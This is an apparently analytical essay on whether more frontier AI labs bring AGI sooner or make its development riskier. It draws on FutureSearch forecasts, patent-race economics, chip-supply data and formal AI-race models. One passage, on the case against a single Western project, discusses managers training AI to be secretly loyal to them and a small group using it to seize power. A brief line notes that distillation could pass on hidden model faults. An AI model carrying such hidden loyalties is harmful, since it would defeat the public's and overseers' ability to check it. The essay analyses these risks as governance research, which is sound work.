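Forecasting how many of the six labs will have had a frontier model by the start of 2032 requires an estimate of each lab's chance. FutureSearch's ranges run from the 10th percentile to the 90th, so drawing a straight line between the published dates gives a rough estimate. For example, Ineffable has a 10 percent chance by August 2029 and a 50 percent chance by October 2036, so its chance by January 2032 is a little under 25 percent. Rounded to the nearest 5 percent, the chances are 55 percent for Safe Superintelligence, 50 percent each for Reflection and Thinking Machines, 25 percent for Ineffable, 20 percent for Discovery Loop and 15 percent for AMI Labs.

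The expected number is simply the sum of the chances:

0.55 + 0.50 + 0.50 + 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 2.15.

This holds regardless of how the labs' outcomes are related. If each lab succeeded or failed independently, with its own probability, there would be a 6 percent chance that none of the six reached the frontier and an 11 percent chance that at least four did.

The six labs' chances are connected, though. All six would find it easier to catch up if progress at the leading labs slowed down, and harder if the leaders used AI to speed up their research and kept the results to themselves. Suppose these two futures are equally likely, and the labs' chances in each are as follows. The numbers are invented, but each lab's two chances average to the one given above.

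| Laboratory | If the leaders slow down | If the leaders pull away | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | 90% | 20% | 55% |
| Reflection AI | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Ineffable Intelligence | 45% | 5% | 25% |
| Discovery Loop | 35% | 5% | 20% |
| AMI Labs | 25% | 5% | 15% |
| Expected number | 3.55 | 0.75 | 2.15 |

The expected number is still 2.15, but the chance that none of the labs makes it has risen from 6 percent to 22, and the chance that at least four do has risen from 11 percent to 26. In general, if *p*<sub>i</sub> is the chance for lab *i*, the variance of the number that succeed is

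Σ *p*<sub>i</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>i</sub>) + 2 Σ<sub>i&lt;j</sub> Cov(*i*, *j*).

The covariance Cov(*i*, *j*) is positive when one lab's success makes another's more likely, and zero when the two are independent. In the example, the shared cause raises the standard deviation (the square root of the variance, a measure of spread) from 1.1 labs to 1.7.

Competition for places has the opposite effect and narrows the range. If Reflection takes fifth place, Thinking Machines has to beat another lab to get in, so one lab's success makes another's a little less likely. This effect is limited because FutureSearch asks when each lab *first* has a frontier model, and more than five developers can pass through the top five over five years. The expected number of 2.15 therefore includes any of the six labs that reach the frontier in, say, 2029 and then drop out, so the number at the frontier in January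 2032 could be lower.

A shared cause also means that one lab's progress is evidence about the others. If the six labs were unconnected, news that Safe Superintelligence had reached the frontier would leave the expected number of the other five to do so at 1.6. Under the two futures in the table, that news would make it 82 percent likely that the leaders had slowed down, and the expected number would rise to about 2.3. If Safe Superintelligence had not reached the frontier by January 2032, the expected number would fall to about 0.8.

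## Do more contenders bring general AI sooner?

FutureSearch's dates imply that about two of its six new labs will have reached the frontier by 2032. Whether they would bring AGI sooner depends on how much they add to existing work. Around 1980, economists studied the same question for patents.

In their models, a firm can spend money to raise its chance of making an invention soon, but it can't guarantee one. That chance is its hazard rate, the probability per year that it succeeds, given that it hasn't succeeded yet. If a single lab has a hazard rate of 0.1 a year, the expected wait for AGI is ten years. When several such labs work independently, their rates add up, so the expected wait with *n* labs is 10/*n* years. A second lab therefore brings the date forward by five years on average, but a tenth by only about six weeks.

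This sum assumes that a newcomer doesn't affect the others. In practice, a newcomer may change how much the others spend and may take chips and staff from them.

### How rivals change each other's spending

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modeled identical firms competing for a prize that only the first to succeed wins. Each firm spends less as rivals join, but the invention still comes sooner on average because the extra firms more than make up for the cuts. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, changed one assumption and found that each firm spends more as rivals join.

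Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, traced the difference between Loury's result and Lee and Wilde's to when firms pay for research. In Loury's model, firms commit their whole budget at the start. A new rival lowers each firm's chance of winning without reducing what it must pay, so each firm commits less. In Lee and Wilde's model, firms pay each year until one succeeds. A new rival still lowers each firm's chance of winning, but it also shortens the time each firm expects to pay, so each firm spends more per year.

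To compare the two, assume that a firm must quadruple its spending to double its hazard rate, and ignore interest. For a prize of $800 billion, two of Loury's firms commit $100 billion each, and four commit $75 billion each. Going from two firms to four cuts the expected wait by 42 percent. Under Lee and Wilde's assumption, the same change raises each firm's annual spending by about 65 percent and cuts the expected wait by 61 percent.

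Anthropic's commitments of roughly $800 billion for computing power are close to the up-front cost in Loury's model, while Reflection AI's cancellable lease of SpaceX chips is closer to the ongoing cost in Lee and Wilde's.

Both results depend on the winner keeping the prize. Reinganum also considered what happens when others can copy the winner immediately and at no cost. In her example, each firm would earn 44 percent of a patent's value if there were two firms and 3 percent if there were ten. Every additional firm then makes the others do less research, and with enough firms hardly anyone does any. AI falls between these two cases, since followers need months to catch up. The labs in Gan's model race hard even when late finishers have a good chance of the prize, so copying probably weakens the effect of new rivals without reversing it.

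These models also leave out experience. Doraszelski (2003) points out that in them, what a firm has already learned doesn't affect its current effort. A lab that has worked for ten years would be no more likely to succeed next year than a new lab with the same budget. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* objects that such a contest isn't a race, because no firm can ever pull ahead.

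Some later models allow one firm to be ahead of the others. In *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, Gilbert (2006) describes models in which a firm succeeds once its total research passes a threshold. A leader that is far enough ahead then works at the same pace however many stragglers join. If AGI is like that, a start-up with no prospect of a frontier model before 2036 won't make OpenAI or Anthropic work faster. But Doraszelski found in simulations that where luck matters as well as experience, a leader may ease off and rely on what it already knows while a follower works harder to catch up. Gilbert concludes that no single prediction about competition and research holds under all conditions.

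### Dividing a fixed supply

So far each new firm has brought its own resources. If labs instead split a fixed amount of computing power, and each lab's hazard rate is proportional to the square root of its share, the expected wait depends on whether they work independently. Suppose a lab with all the computing power has a rate of 0.1 a year, for an expected wait of ten years. Four labs with a quarter each have rates of 0.05, because the square root of a quarter is a half. If they work independently, their combined rate is 0.2 and the expected wait falls to five years. If they all try the same ideas in the same order, they succeed or fail together, so the combined rate is only 0.05 and the expected wait rises to twenty years.

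In general, *n* equal labs do better than one only if their work amounts to more than √*n* independent efforts, so nine labs would need more than three. This threshold assumes diminishing returns to chips. If doubling a lab's chips doubled its hazard rate, dividing the supply among independent labs would make no difference. If very large training runs paid off more than proportionally, dividing the supply would delay general AI.

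Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that at the end of 2025, OpenAI used computing power equal to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's lab 1.0 million and xAI 0.6 million. Under the square-root rule, the five labs working independently would have 2.2 times the hazard rate of one lab with all that computing power. If they completely duplicated each other's work, they would have about half the single lab's rate. The calculation is rough, partly because many of the chips serve customers, including about half of OpenAI's in 2025.

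The labs duplicate some work. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic each used scarce computing power to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, though one refutation would have been enough. But David Silver and Yann LeCun are trying methods that the leaders have mostly neglected. If its method works, a lab like theirs may do more to speed up AGI than a sixth company training large language models with the same number of chips.

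The nature of the problem also affects how well several labs can share the work. Levin and Maas, in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, use the term "surface area" for how easily people can divide a problem into parts and work on them at the same time. They argue that the United States probably wouldn't have built an atomic bomb by 1935 even if it had spent 40 percent of its output on the project from 1932. Physicists hadn't yet broken the task into pieces, such as separating isotopes, that engineers could tackle in parallel.

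In 2020, Levin and Maas thought AGI was probably still at that stage. They noted that no AI lab had secured even a few billion dollars a year, and that an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, about $80 billion a year, would be beyond private companies. Anthropic now spends close to $40 billion a year on computing power and infrastructure, and OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing power in 2026. Investors evidently believe that money can now buy progress, though much of this spending goes to serving customers.

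### Do newcomers add chips or take them?

The supply of AI chips is growing fast, but more slowly than before. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over the latest year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, while capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold.

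Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* explains that factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mainly for video games, when ChatGPT came out in 2022. Factories could therefore switch to AI from other products. Much less capacity is now left to switch. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took more than 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced chip packaging in 2025. They took only about 12 percent of the most advanced logic chips, so AI companies could still outbid phone makers for those. But all three big memory suppliers have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that the shortage should last through 2027.

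More money eventually increases the memory supply. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, one of the three memory makers. Until such lines open, a new contender gets memory mostly by outbidding another buyer. Conversely, when American export controls largely closed the Chinese market to the suppliers, the four American chip designers were increasing production, and they took nearly all the memory in the second half of 2025.

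When a contender buys more chips, the buyers who go without may be outside the race. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-supplied labs used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The rest went to smaller developers and to other uses, such as recommending social media posts. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 percent. If they started with 20 percent and quadrupled their supply each year while the world's tripled, their share would reach about 80 percent within five years. After that, contenders could gain few chips except at each other's expense.

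By May 2026, competition for chips had raised the price of an hour on a graphics processor by about 30 percent since the start of the year, so a lab with a fixed budget could buy nearly a quarter fewer hours. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the largest cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion that year and still not buy enough computing power to meet demand. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists an August analysis of Anthropic that found financing unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth. If the leading labs are short of chips more than money, a newcomer with another $10 billion adds less to the total effort than it would have in 2023.

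xAI is a newcomer that did add something. Since it opened its Colossus 1 data center in 2024, the record for the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months, by Epoch AI's count, and the top spot has passed between several companies. xAI later rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic, so its entry ended up supplying a rival. But Nvidia could probably have sold the chips to someone else. What xAI added was mainly the speed with which it put them to work.

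New contenders have even less effect on the supply of experienced researchers. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg offered enormous pay packages to attract top people to Meta's lab. Such hiring helps the lab, but the people it hires were mostly working on AI already. It brings AGI sooner only if they achieve more in their new jobs, for instance because they have more chips or can pursue an idea that their old employer had rejected. AI is doing a growing share of the research, which may ease the shortage of people but uses still more chips.

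### ChatGPT and DeepSeek

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Google's management declared a "code red" in December. The company announced its own chatbot, Bard, on February 6, 2023, and opened it to the public in March. Bard ran on a version of LaMDA, a model that Google had announced in 2021 but not made generally available. Competition therefore sped up the release of Google's chatbot much more than it sped up Google's ability to build one.

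Other companies had also held models back. Anthropic trained its first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose not to release it that year. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 by August 2022 but did not release it until March 2023. In November 2022, it launched ChatGPT with an older model.

Google's hesitation fits an argument by the economist Kenneth Arrow, which Gilbert describes. A monopolist has less to gain from an invention than a newcomer, because the new product replaces some of the monopolist's existing profits. A chatbot that gives direct answers threatens the advertising around search results, and OpenAI had no such advertising to lose. This suggests that the first serious challenger to an established company speeds up development more than the fifth does.

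ChatGPT probably also brought later capabilities forward by attracting investment. Epoch AI credits ChatGPT's success with setting off the investment boom in which Nvidia's AI-related sales rose more than fourfold in 2023. Developers could use the chips they bought to train better models over the following years. It is harder to tell how much of this was due to rivalry. A company with no rivals would also have bought many chips after gaining hundreds of millions of users, though perhaps less urgently.

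Release dates moved less in the second case. On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released its open-weight reasoning model R1. A week later Sam Altman called it impressive and promised that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released its small reasoning model o3-mini on January 31, about when it had said in December that it would. The full o3 was supposed to follow shortly afterwards but didn't come out until April.

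OpenAI did change what it offered. Three days after R1 appeared, Altman announced that free ChatGPT users would get o3-mini, and in February the company began showing users more of the model's reasoning, as DeepSeek already did. These changes gave the public more access to a model OpenAI had already built.

R1 had no obvious effect on investment either. Investors briefly feared that cheap models would reduce demand for chips, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. Yet the largest cloud companies increased their capital spending by about 70 percent in 2025, growth that Epoch AI describes as relatively steady. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also found that this spending had quadrupled since GPT-4's release, in line with Epoch AI's earlier projection. R1 may have prevented a slowdown, but the spending totals can be explained without assuming that it did.

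The pace of releases in 2026, with the top ranking changing hands within weeks, is an equally poor guide to how fast capabilities are improving. A company that fears losing customers may release a model in October that it would otherwise have kept until January. Capabilities then appear to advance three months sooner, although the lab has learned nothing new. An earlier release brings AGI closer only if the lab learns from its users or spends the extra revenue on research.

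### Using the number in a forecast

AGI forecasts based on trends in spending, computing power or test scores already reflect competition between companies, so shortening them because many companies are racing would count that competition twice. For example, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that the leading company's costs and revenue will each roughly triple every year, and companies spend at that rate partly because they have rivals. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* also accounts for several labs sharing the supply of chips when it estimates the largest possible training run.

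Suppose a forecaster concludes from such trends that AGI has a hazard rate of 0.2 a year, and so expects to wait five years. The work of all five leading labs produced the trend, so the rate shouldn't be multiplied by five. The forecaster should instead ask how a sixth lab would change the forecast. The answers below use the square-root rule and Epoch AI's figures for the five labs, and assume the newcomer ends up with a tenth of the chips.

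| What the sixth lab does | Change in the expected date |
|---|---|
| Brings its own chips and works independently | About 8 months sooner |
| Takes chips from the other five and works independently | About 5 months sooner |
| Takes chips from the other five and repeats their work | About 3 months later |

These figures are only as reliable as the square-root rule, but they are small compared with the uncertainty in most forecasts of AGI. A forecaster should therefore move the date only for a newcomer that the trend doesn't already account for, and by an amount that depends on its chips and ideas. The date should move by months for a company with a new method and its own supply of memory, and hardly at all for another chatbot company bidding for the same chips.

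Total resources could matter more than the number of labs. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan project get* estimates that a single national project with the same share of American output as the Apollo program, $244 billion a year for three years, could carry out a training run about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, around two years ahead of schedule. The largest cloud companies together already invest nearly three times that much a year, but spread it over many data centers and uses. If governments pooled those resources, larger training runs could come sooner, although a single project might also abandon approaches that separate labs would have kept trying.

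Adding contenders also does less to bring AGI sooner if the problem may be hard for all of them. With ten independent labs, each known to have a hazard rate of 0.1 a year, the chance of AGI within five years is 99 percent. If the rate is instead equally likely to be 0.19 for every lab or 0.01 for every lab, the average is still 0.1, but the chance drops to 70 percent, because in the harder case ten labs have less than a 40 percent chance. A forecaster with this uncertainty would learn more from evidence about how hard the problem is than from news of an eleventh lab.

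## Do more contenders make development less safe?

A developer that tests a model for another month loses a month of sales and may lose its lead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that, for this reason, companies that work hard to reduce risk may lose out to less cautious competitors. It adds that much of the harm from AI falls on people outside the company, so a developer would have too little reason to prevent it even without competitors.

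One competitor is enough to create this pressure. It is harder to say whether a fifth or tenth competitor makes it worse, because nobody can rerun the race with fewer labs. Most of the argument therefore rests on mathematical models, whose results differ on whether extra contenders raise or lower the danger.

### Skill, caution and enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and only the winner's AI matters. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum μ, then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

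A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's "enmity". At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. A company that would go bankrupt if it came second has high enmity in this sense, even if it bears its rivals no ill will.

The maximum μ measures how much skill matters compared with caution. If μ is 1, the most skilled team's advantage over the least skilled equals what a team gains by dropping every precaution. If μ is 5, the skill advantage is five times that gain, so skimping on safety seldom changes who wins.

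How much safety the teams choose depends on what they know. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, so each of *n* teams has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ, however many rivals it has. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so it gains *se*ε/μ. The extra danger costs it something only if it wins, which makes the cost ε/*n*. Gain and cost balance at

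*s* = μ/(*en*),

or at full safety if this is more than 1. Extra teams leave the gain from cutting corners unchanged but reduce its cost, so everyone takes less care.

In the second case, each team knows only its own capability. A team with capability *x* then chooses

*s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1),

again up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take the greatest risks, because they need to in order to have a chance, but the most capable team still wins.

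In the third case, everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader has to worry only about the runner-up. If the leader is ahead by Δ, it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. At any higher level, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to drop enough of its own precautions to overtake. Adding teams narrows the average gap between the top two, which is μ/(*n* + 1), or a third of μ for two teams and a sixth for five.

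The table gives the chance of disaster when enmity is 0.5.

| What teams know | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 5 | Five teams, μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

In this model, extra teams usually make development more dangerous, sometimes much more. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. Only weak teams then cut corners, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. At this enmity, five teams become safer than two once μ passes about 3.8, when the risk is only about 5 percent. The formulas also make five teams safer than two at any μ if enmity is below about 0.09, meaning that teams don't much mind losing.

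Real labs fall between the second and third cases, since they can test each other's public models but not the unreleased ones. In the third case, a start-up that enters in fifth place doesn't change the gap between the top two, so the leader takes as much care as before. FutureSearch's median forecasts put none of the six new labs it considered at the frontier before 2031, so on this reasoning they add little danger for now.

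### Dividing the same resources

In that model, each new team brings its own capability. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead divide a fixed pool of resources among firms, each of which splits its share between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, each puts a larger part of its share into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

A firm's expected gain from AGI shrinks as the field grows, and above a critical number of firms it becomes negative. A hypothetical example shows why firms still race. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the winner if there is no catastrophe, and every firm loses 50 if there is one. With three firms and a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, each firm expects to gain 26.7 from possibly winning and lose 10 from a possible catastrophe, for a net gain of 16.7. With ten firms and a 35 percent chance, each expects to gain 6.5 and lose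 17.5, for a net loss of 11. All ten would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that left while the other nine carried on as before would still expect to lose 17.5 and would give up the expected gain of 6.5. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the paper's three authors, told UChicago Harris (2026), where she teaches, that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

This helps explain why heads of AI companies warn about AI and ask for regulation while building AI as fast as they can. Above the critical number, a rule that slowed everyone down would benefit the firms themselves.

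Giving every firm more money or chips always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer when the number of firms is below the same critical number, because firms use some of the extra resources for safety, but more dangerous when there are more firms than that. A plausible reason for the difference is that firms in a small field expect to gain from AGI and so have something to protect.

A limit on chips could therefore backfire. It would delay AGI regardless of the number of firms, but it would make AGI safer if there are many and more dangerous if there are only a few. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Mergers would have a similar effect without extra money, since merging six equal firms into three doubles each firm's resources. The theory doesn't establish whether the number of leading labs today is above or below the critical number,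 which a government would need to know before choosing between a tax and a subsidy.

Another contender can also improve safety if it has different aims. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a government project putting safety before speed could make private firms more cautious. A private lab with the same resources but the usual aims would not have this effect.

### Haste without smaller safety budgets

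Gan studies a danger that would remain even if no lab cut its safety budget. In his model, every lab devotes 5 percent of its computing power to safety research and chooses how much of the rest to spend on making its AI more capable. Safety knowledge builds up month by month, so a slower lab knows more by the time it reaches each level of capability. Gan calls the reduction in danger from waiting one more month the "value of a month". At a value of 1 percent, each extra month lowers the total hazard by 0.01.

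A lab delays only if a month is worth more to it than the delay costs. Waiting has the ordinary cost of getting paid later, at a discount rate *r*. It also lowers the lab's chance of winning the commercial prize, by an amount that depends on κ, which measures how strongly the contest rewards an early finish, and on π, the prize's share of what the whole industry will be worth. With *N* equal labs, these costs come to *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N* per month. But since each lab causes only one *N*th of the industry's hazard, it counts only one *N*th of the value of a month. Multiplying both sides by *N* gives the value a month must have before a racing lab will accept the delay:

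*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Gan calls this the lab's hurdle. With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, a κ of 0.075 and a π of one half, the hurdle is 8.3 percent a month, of which 7.5 percentage points come from the contest. If a common rule set the same pace for every lab, the hurdle would be only the discount rate, because a delay that applied to everyone wouldn't change anyone's chance of winning.

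The next table shows what the labs do during the takeoff from automated machine-learning engineering to superhuman science.

| Labs | Hurdle per month | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 10.6% or 12.5% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
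| Three, under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A fifth lab does not increase the danger because four labs already spend as much as they can on capability, leaving only 5 percent for safety.

These inputs describe a scenario rather than estimate the real risk. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan fitted κ to the 50 percent of computing power, so the row for three labs repeats his input and only the other rows are results. When he starts from a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead, a common rule reduces it to 3.8 percent. For takeoffs shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes three labs settle on spending half of their computing power.

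Gan's main version also assumes that the industry's hazard at a given pace is the same however many labs there are, so another lab adds danger only by making the others hurry. If each lab's project instead carries its own fixed hazard, his formula gives a hurdle of 7.5 percent for two labs, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five, so individual labs may hurry slightly less as the field grows beyond three. The total danger still rises in every case he calculated, from one lab to five, because more projects can go wrong.

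He also finds that devoting more computing power to safety helps less than one might hope. If every lab has to use 25 percent of its computing power for safety instead of 5, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 percent. The labs offset part of the benefit by moving another quarter of their computing power from serving customers to improving capability.

### Publishing everything, or slowing down alone

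If all labs published their findings immediately, the contest would end, and Gan's labs would slow to the pace a common rule would set, even without such a rule. Publication would also make each lab's research move every lab forward, so a lab would weigh the whole hazard it causes against its own gain from finishing sooner. Without this sharing, labs would take 55 months and run a 12 percent risk even if the prize didn't depend on speed, compared with 69 months and 6 percent under immediate publication.

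In practice, publication would achieve less. A lab that publishes three months late keeps a three-month head start, and one that keeps some research secret has a reason to hurry with it. Gan leaves out that foreign rivals could also read the findings, and he counts only the danger of losing control of AI. Publication might reduce that danger but increase the danger from criminals. If every advance became public at once, they would get it too, and an attack using a published method could do great harm without any AI escaping control.

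A lab that slows down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If one of three labs cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent of its computing power, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule would bring.

The number of labs affects whether one lab's restraint leads the others to slow down. When *N* labs start from equal positions and one slows down slightly, the others follow only if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times each lab's other business. This is always true with two labs. With three, the prize must be worth more than three times that business, and with five, more than fifteen times. If it is worth less, the others speed up because the slowdown has improved their chances of winning. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful,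 and expect competitors to slow down when one firm makes a believable commitment to caution.

### Why two rivals might be the worst number

A year before that joint paper, Polborn, one of its three authors, reached the opposite conclusion about the effect of more competitors. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) argues that the danger is greatest with exactly two competitors and falls as others join.

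In Polborn's model, each developer chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Loosening the restriction makes the technology more powerful, but beyond some unknown level of power, the technology destroys everyone. His example is the atomic bomb, which some scientists in 1942 feared might ignite the atmosphere. A lone developer stays within the level it knows to be safe because it has nobody to beat, but when there are two, each has a reason to go a little further than the other.

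If developer *i* chooses a looseness of *x*<sub>i</sub>, its chance of winning is *x*<sub>i</sub><sup>α</sup> divided by the sum of the same expression for all *N* developers. The number α shows how decisive a small advantage is. Winning is worth π, on a scale where a catastrophe costs 1. If the risk rises in a straight line with looseness, the chance of catastrophe is

1 / [1 + *N*²(1 + π/*N*)/((*N* − 1)απ)].

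Suppose that winning is only a tenth as good as a catastrophe is bad. With an α of 3, the risk of catastrophe is 6.7 percent with two developers and 4.5 percent with five. With an α of 30, the risks are 42 and 32 percent. Additional rivals make everyone more careful because a developer who takes a little more risk is less likely to beat four opponents than one, while a catastrophe is equally bad for that developer however many others it also kills.

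Armstrong and colleagues get the opposite result because they assume that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. A team's own corner-cutting can therefore hurt it only if it wins, which becomes less likely as more teams compete. Polborn assumes that all the developers release their technology, so a careless one can cause a catastrophe even if it loses. The assumption made by Armstrong and colleagues fits a race in which everything depends on the first superintelligence, while Polborn's is closer to today's market, where several powerful models are in use at once.

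Polborn's result is less reassuring than it looks because the formula gives only the safest outcome at which no developer wants to change course. There is always another, much worse one, in which every developer has abandoned all restraint. A developer that held back in that situation would give up its chance of winning without making anyone safer. Polborn thinks developers might naturally settle on the safest outcome, but a large group could find that harder than two developers would.

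The level of risk also depends entirely on the developer that values winning most, since the others have to match it. If a third developer joins two ordinary ones and values winning five times as much as they do, the risk at an α of 3 rises from 6.7 to 22 percent. A larger field is more likely to include such a developer. If each developer has a 10 percent chance of valuing winning this much, the average risk is about 10 percent with either two developers or five, so the larger field is no longer safer.

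### Waiting for someone else to go first

Rivalry can also make developers hold back. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two firms in *AI Safety and Competition*. Each can release a new system now or test it first and release it later. Releasing the system shows whether it is safe, and the firm can withdraw it if it isn't. Safe systems always pass the tests, but unsafe ones may pass too. A firm that releases first keeps more than half of the market if its rival follows.

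If tests are perfect, firms learn nothing from releasing early that they couldn't learn by waiting, but they may still rush. Suppose a firm with no competitor earns 1 in each of two periods from a safe system and loses 10 from an unsafe one, and each system has an independent 10 percent chance of being unsafe. An early release then loses 0.1 on average in the first period. Both firms still release early if the first mover would keep more than about 62 percent of the market. Between 56 and 62 percent, each releases early only if it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the "fear of missing out".

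The opposite happens when tests are poor and the two systems are so alike that one is safe only if the other is. Each firm then wants its rival to release first and reveal whether the systems are safe. Suppose the systems have a 13 percent chance of being unsafe, tests catch three-quarters of unsafe systems, and the first mover keeps 55 percent of the market. If both firms release early, each expects to earn 0.22, and if both wait, each expects 0.15. If only one releases early, it expects 0.05 and its rival expects 0.39. Both firms therefore wait, although each would earn more if both released early.

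Choi and colleagues call this "insufficient entry", meaning that too few firms release early, not that too few are in the market. The number is too low only in terms of the firms' joint profits. If an unsafe system would do much more harm to the public than to the firm, the public usually gains when neither firm releases early. The model is therefore some evidence that competition doesn't always produce haste, but it has only two firms, so it can't show what a third or fourth would do. It also doesn't cover a disaster that continues after the firm withdraws its system.

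### One project or several

If rivalry is dangerous, a government could try to end it by merging the labs into one project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes that this would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. The researchers stress their uncertainty and say that no one should be very confident that a merger would be good.

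Today, if one lab's managers trained its AI to be secretly loyal to them, experts at other labs might notice and would have good reason to say so. After a merger, few people outside the project would have the skills to find out. No competitor would force the project to sell its best systems, so it could keep them for itself and its government. A small group with sole access to the most powerful AI would find it easier to seize power and perhaps to keep it permanently. Laws could require outside checks and the sale of AI services, but a powerful enough project could ignore them.

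A merger might not end the race. China could respond by merging its own labs, trying harder to steal the American models or blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. A single project with all the American chips might build a long enough lead to pause for safety. But a government that had created the project to beat China might find it politically difficult to stop at the crucial moment.

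Competition can also encourage safety directly. Labs look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research partly to appear more responsible than their rivals. If customers can tell which systems are safer, they can reward the labs that make them. Forethought thinks these benefits would partly offset the pressure to cut corners, and that regulation could deal with much of the rest.

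Weighing these dangers against each other takes judgement. Suppose that merging three labs lowers the chance of losing control of AI from 15 to 10 percent, but raises the chance of a permanent seizure of power from 2 to 8 percent. The merger then raises the overall chance of a terrible outcome from about 17 percent to about 18. If the chance of a seizure of power rose to only 5 percent, the merger would be worthwhile for someone who thinks the two outcomes equally bad. The models by Armstrong and colleagues, Gan and Polborn leave out the chance of a seizure of power, so they can't show whether having fewer contenders would be better overall.

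Several developers may also try different approaches to safety. Suppose each approach has a 10 percent chance of failing. If five developers all use the same one, there is a 10 percent chance that all their systems fail. If they use five independent approaches, the chance that all five fail falls to 1 in 100,000, but the chance that at least one fails rises to 41 percent.

Whether variety helps therefore depends on how much damage a single failure can do. If five companies' systems help run hospitals and one company's fails, hospitals can switch to another. Choi and colleagues warn that a flaw in a model used by banks, hospitals and power companies could disrupt all of them at once, which is a reason to want alternatives. But if one uncontrolled superintelligence could overpower all the others, the 41 percent is the figure that matters, and it would be safer if everyone used the best available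 approach.

More labs don't guarantee more variety, either. Followers often copy the leaders, and distillation could pass on a model's hidden faults along with its abilities. A lab that finds a new way to make AI safe can contribute without reaching the frontier, if it publishes the method and the leaders adopt it.

### How much first place is worth

In each of the three models with a stated formula and a variable number of developers, the reward for winning matters at least as much as the number of rivals. In Gan's model, halving κ lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent, and removing one of the three labs lowers it to 53 percent. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, with a μ of 1 and public information, five teams with an enmity of 1 have an 83 percent risk. Either halving their enmity or reducing their number to two lowers this to about 67 percent. In Polborn's model,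 making small advantages less decisive by lowering α from 30 to 3 reduces the risk for five developers from 32 to 4.5 percent. If α is high enough, all developers abandon all restraint, however many there are.

A rule that made developers share the prize could therefore be as useful as one that limited their number. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a rule to the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Under a windfall clause, companies promise in advance to donate a large part of any enormous profits they make from AI to good causes.

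For example, suppose that companies with an enmity of 0.5 promise to give away 80 percent of their profits, and that they regard a donation as 40 percent as bad as a disaster. The value of a safe win falls from 1 to 0.68, because the winner values the donations less than its own profits. The value of losing to a safe winner rises from 0.5 to 0.58, because the loser prefers the donations to its rival's profits. Losing is now 15 percent worse than winning, instead of 50 percent, which is equivalent to an enmity of about 0.15. With a μ of 1 and public information, the risk for five companies falls from 67 to 30 percent, below the 42 percent for two companies that give nothing away.

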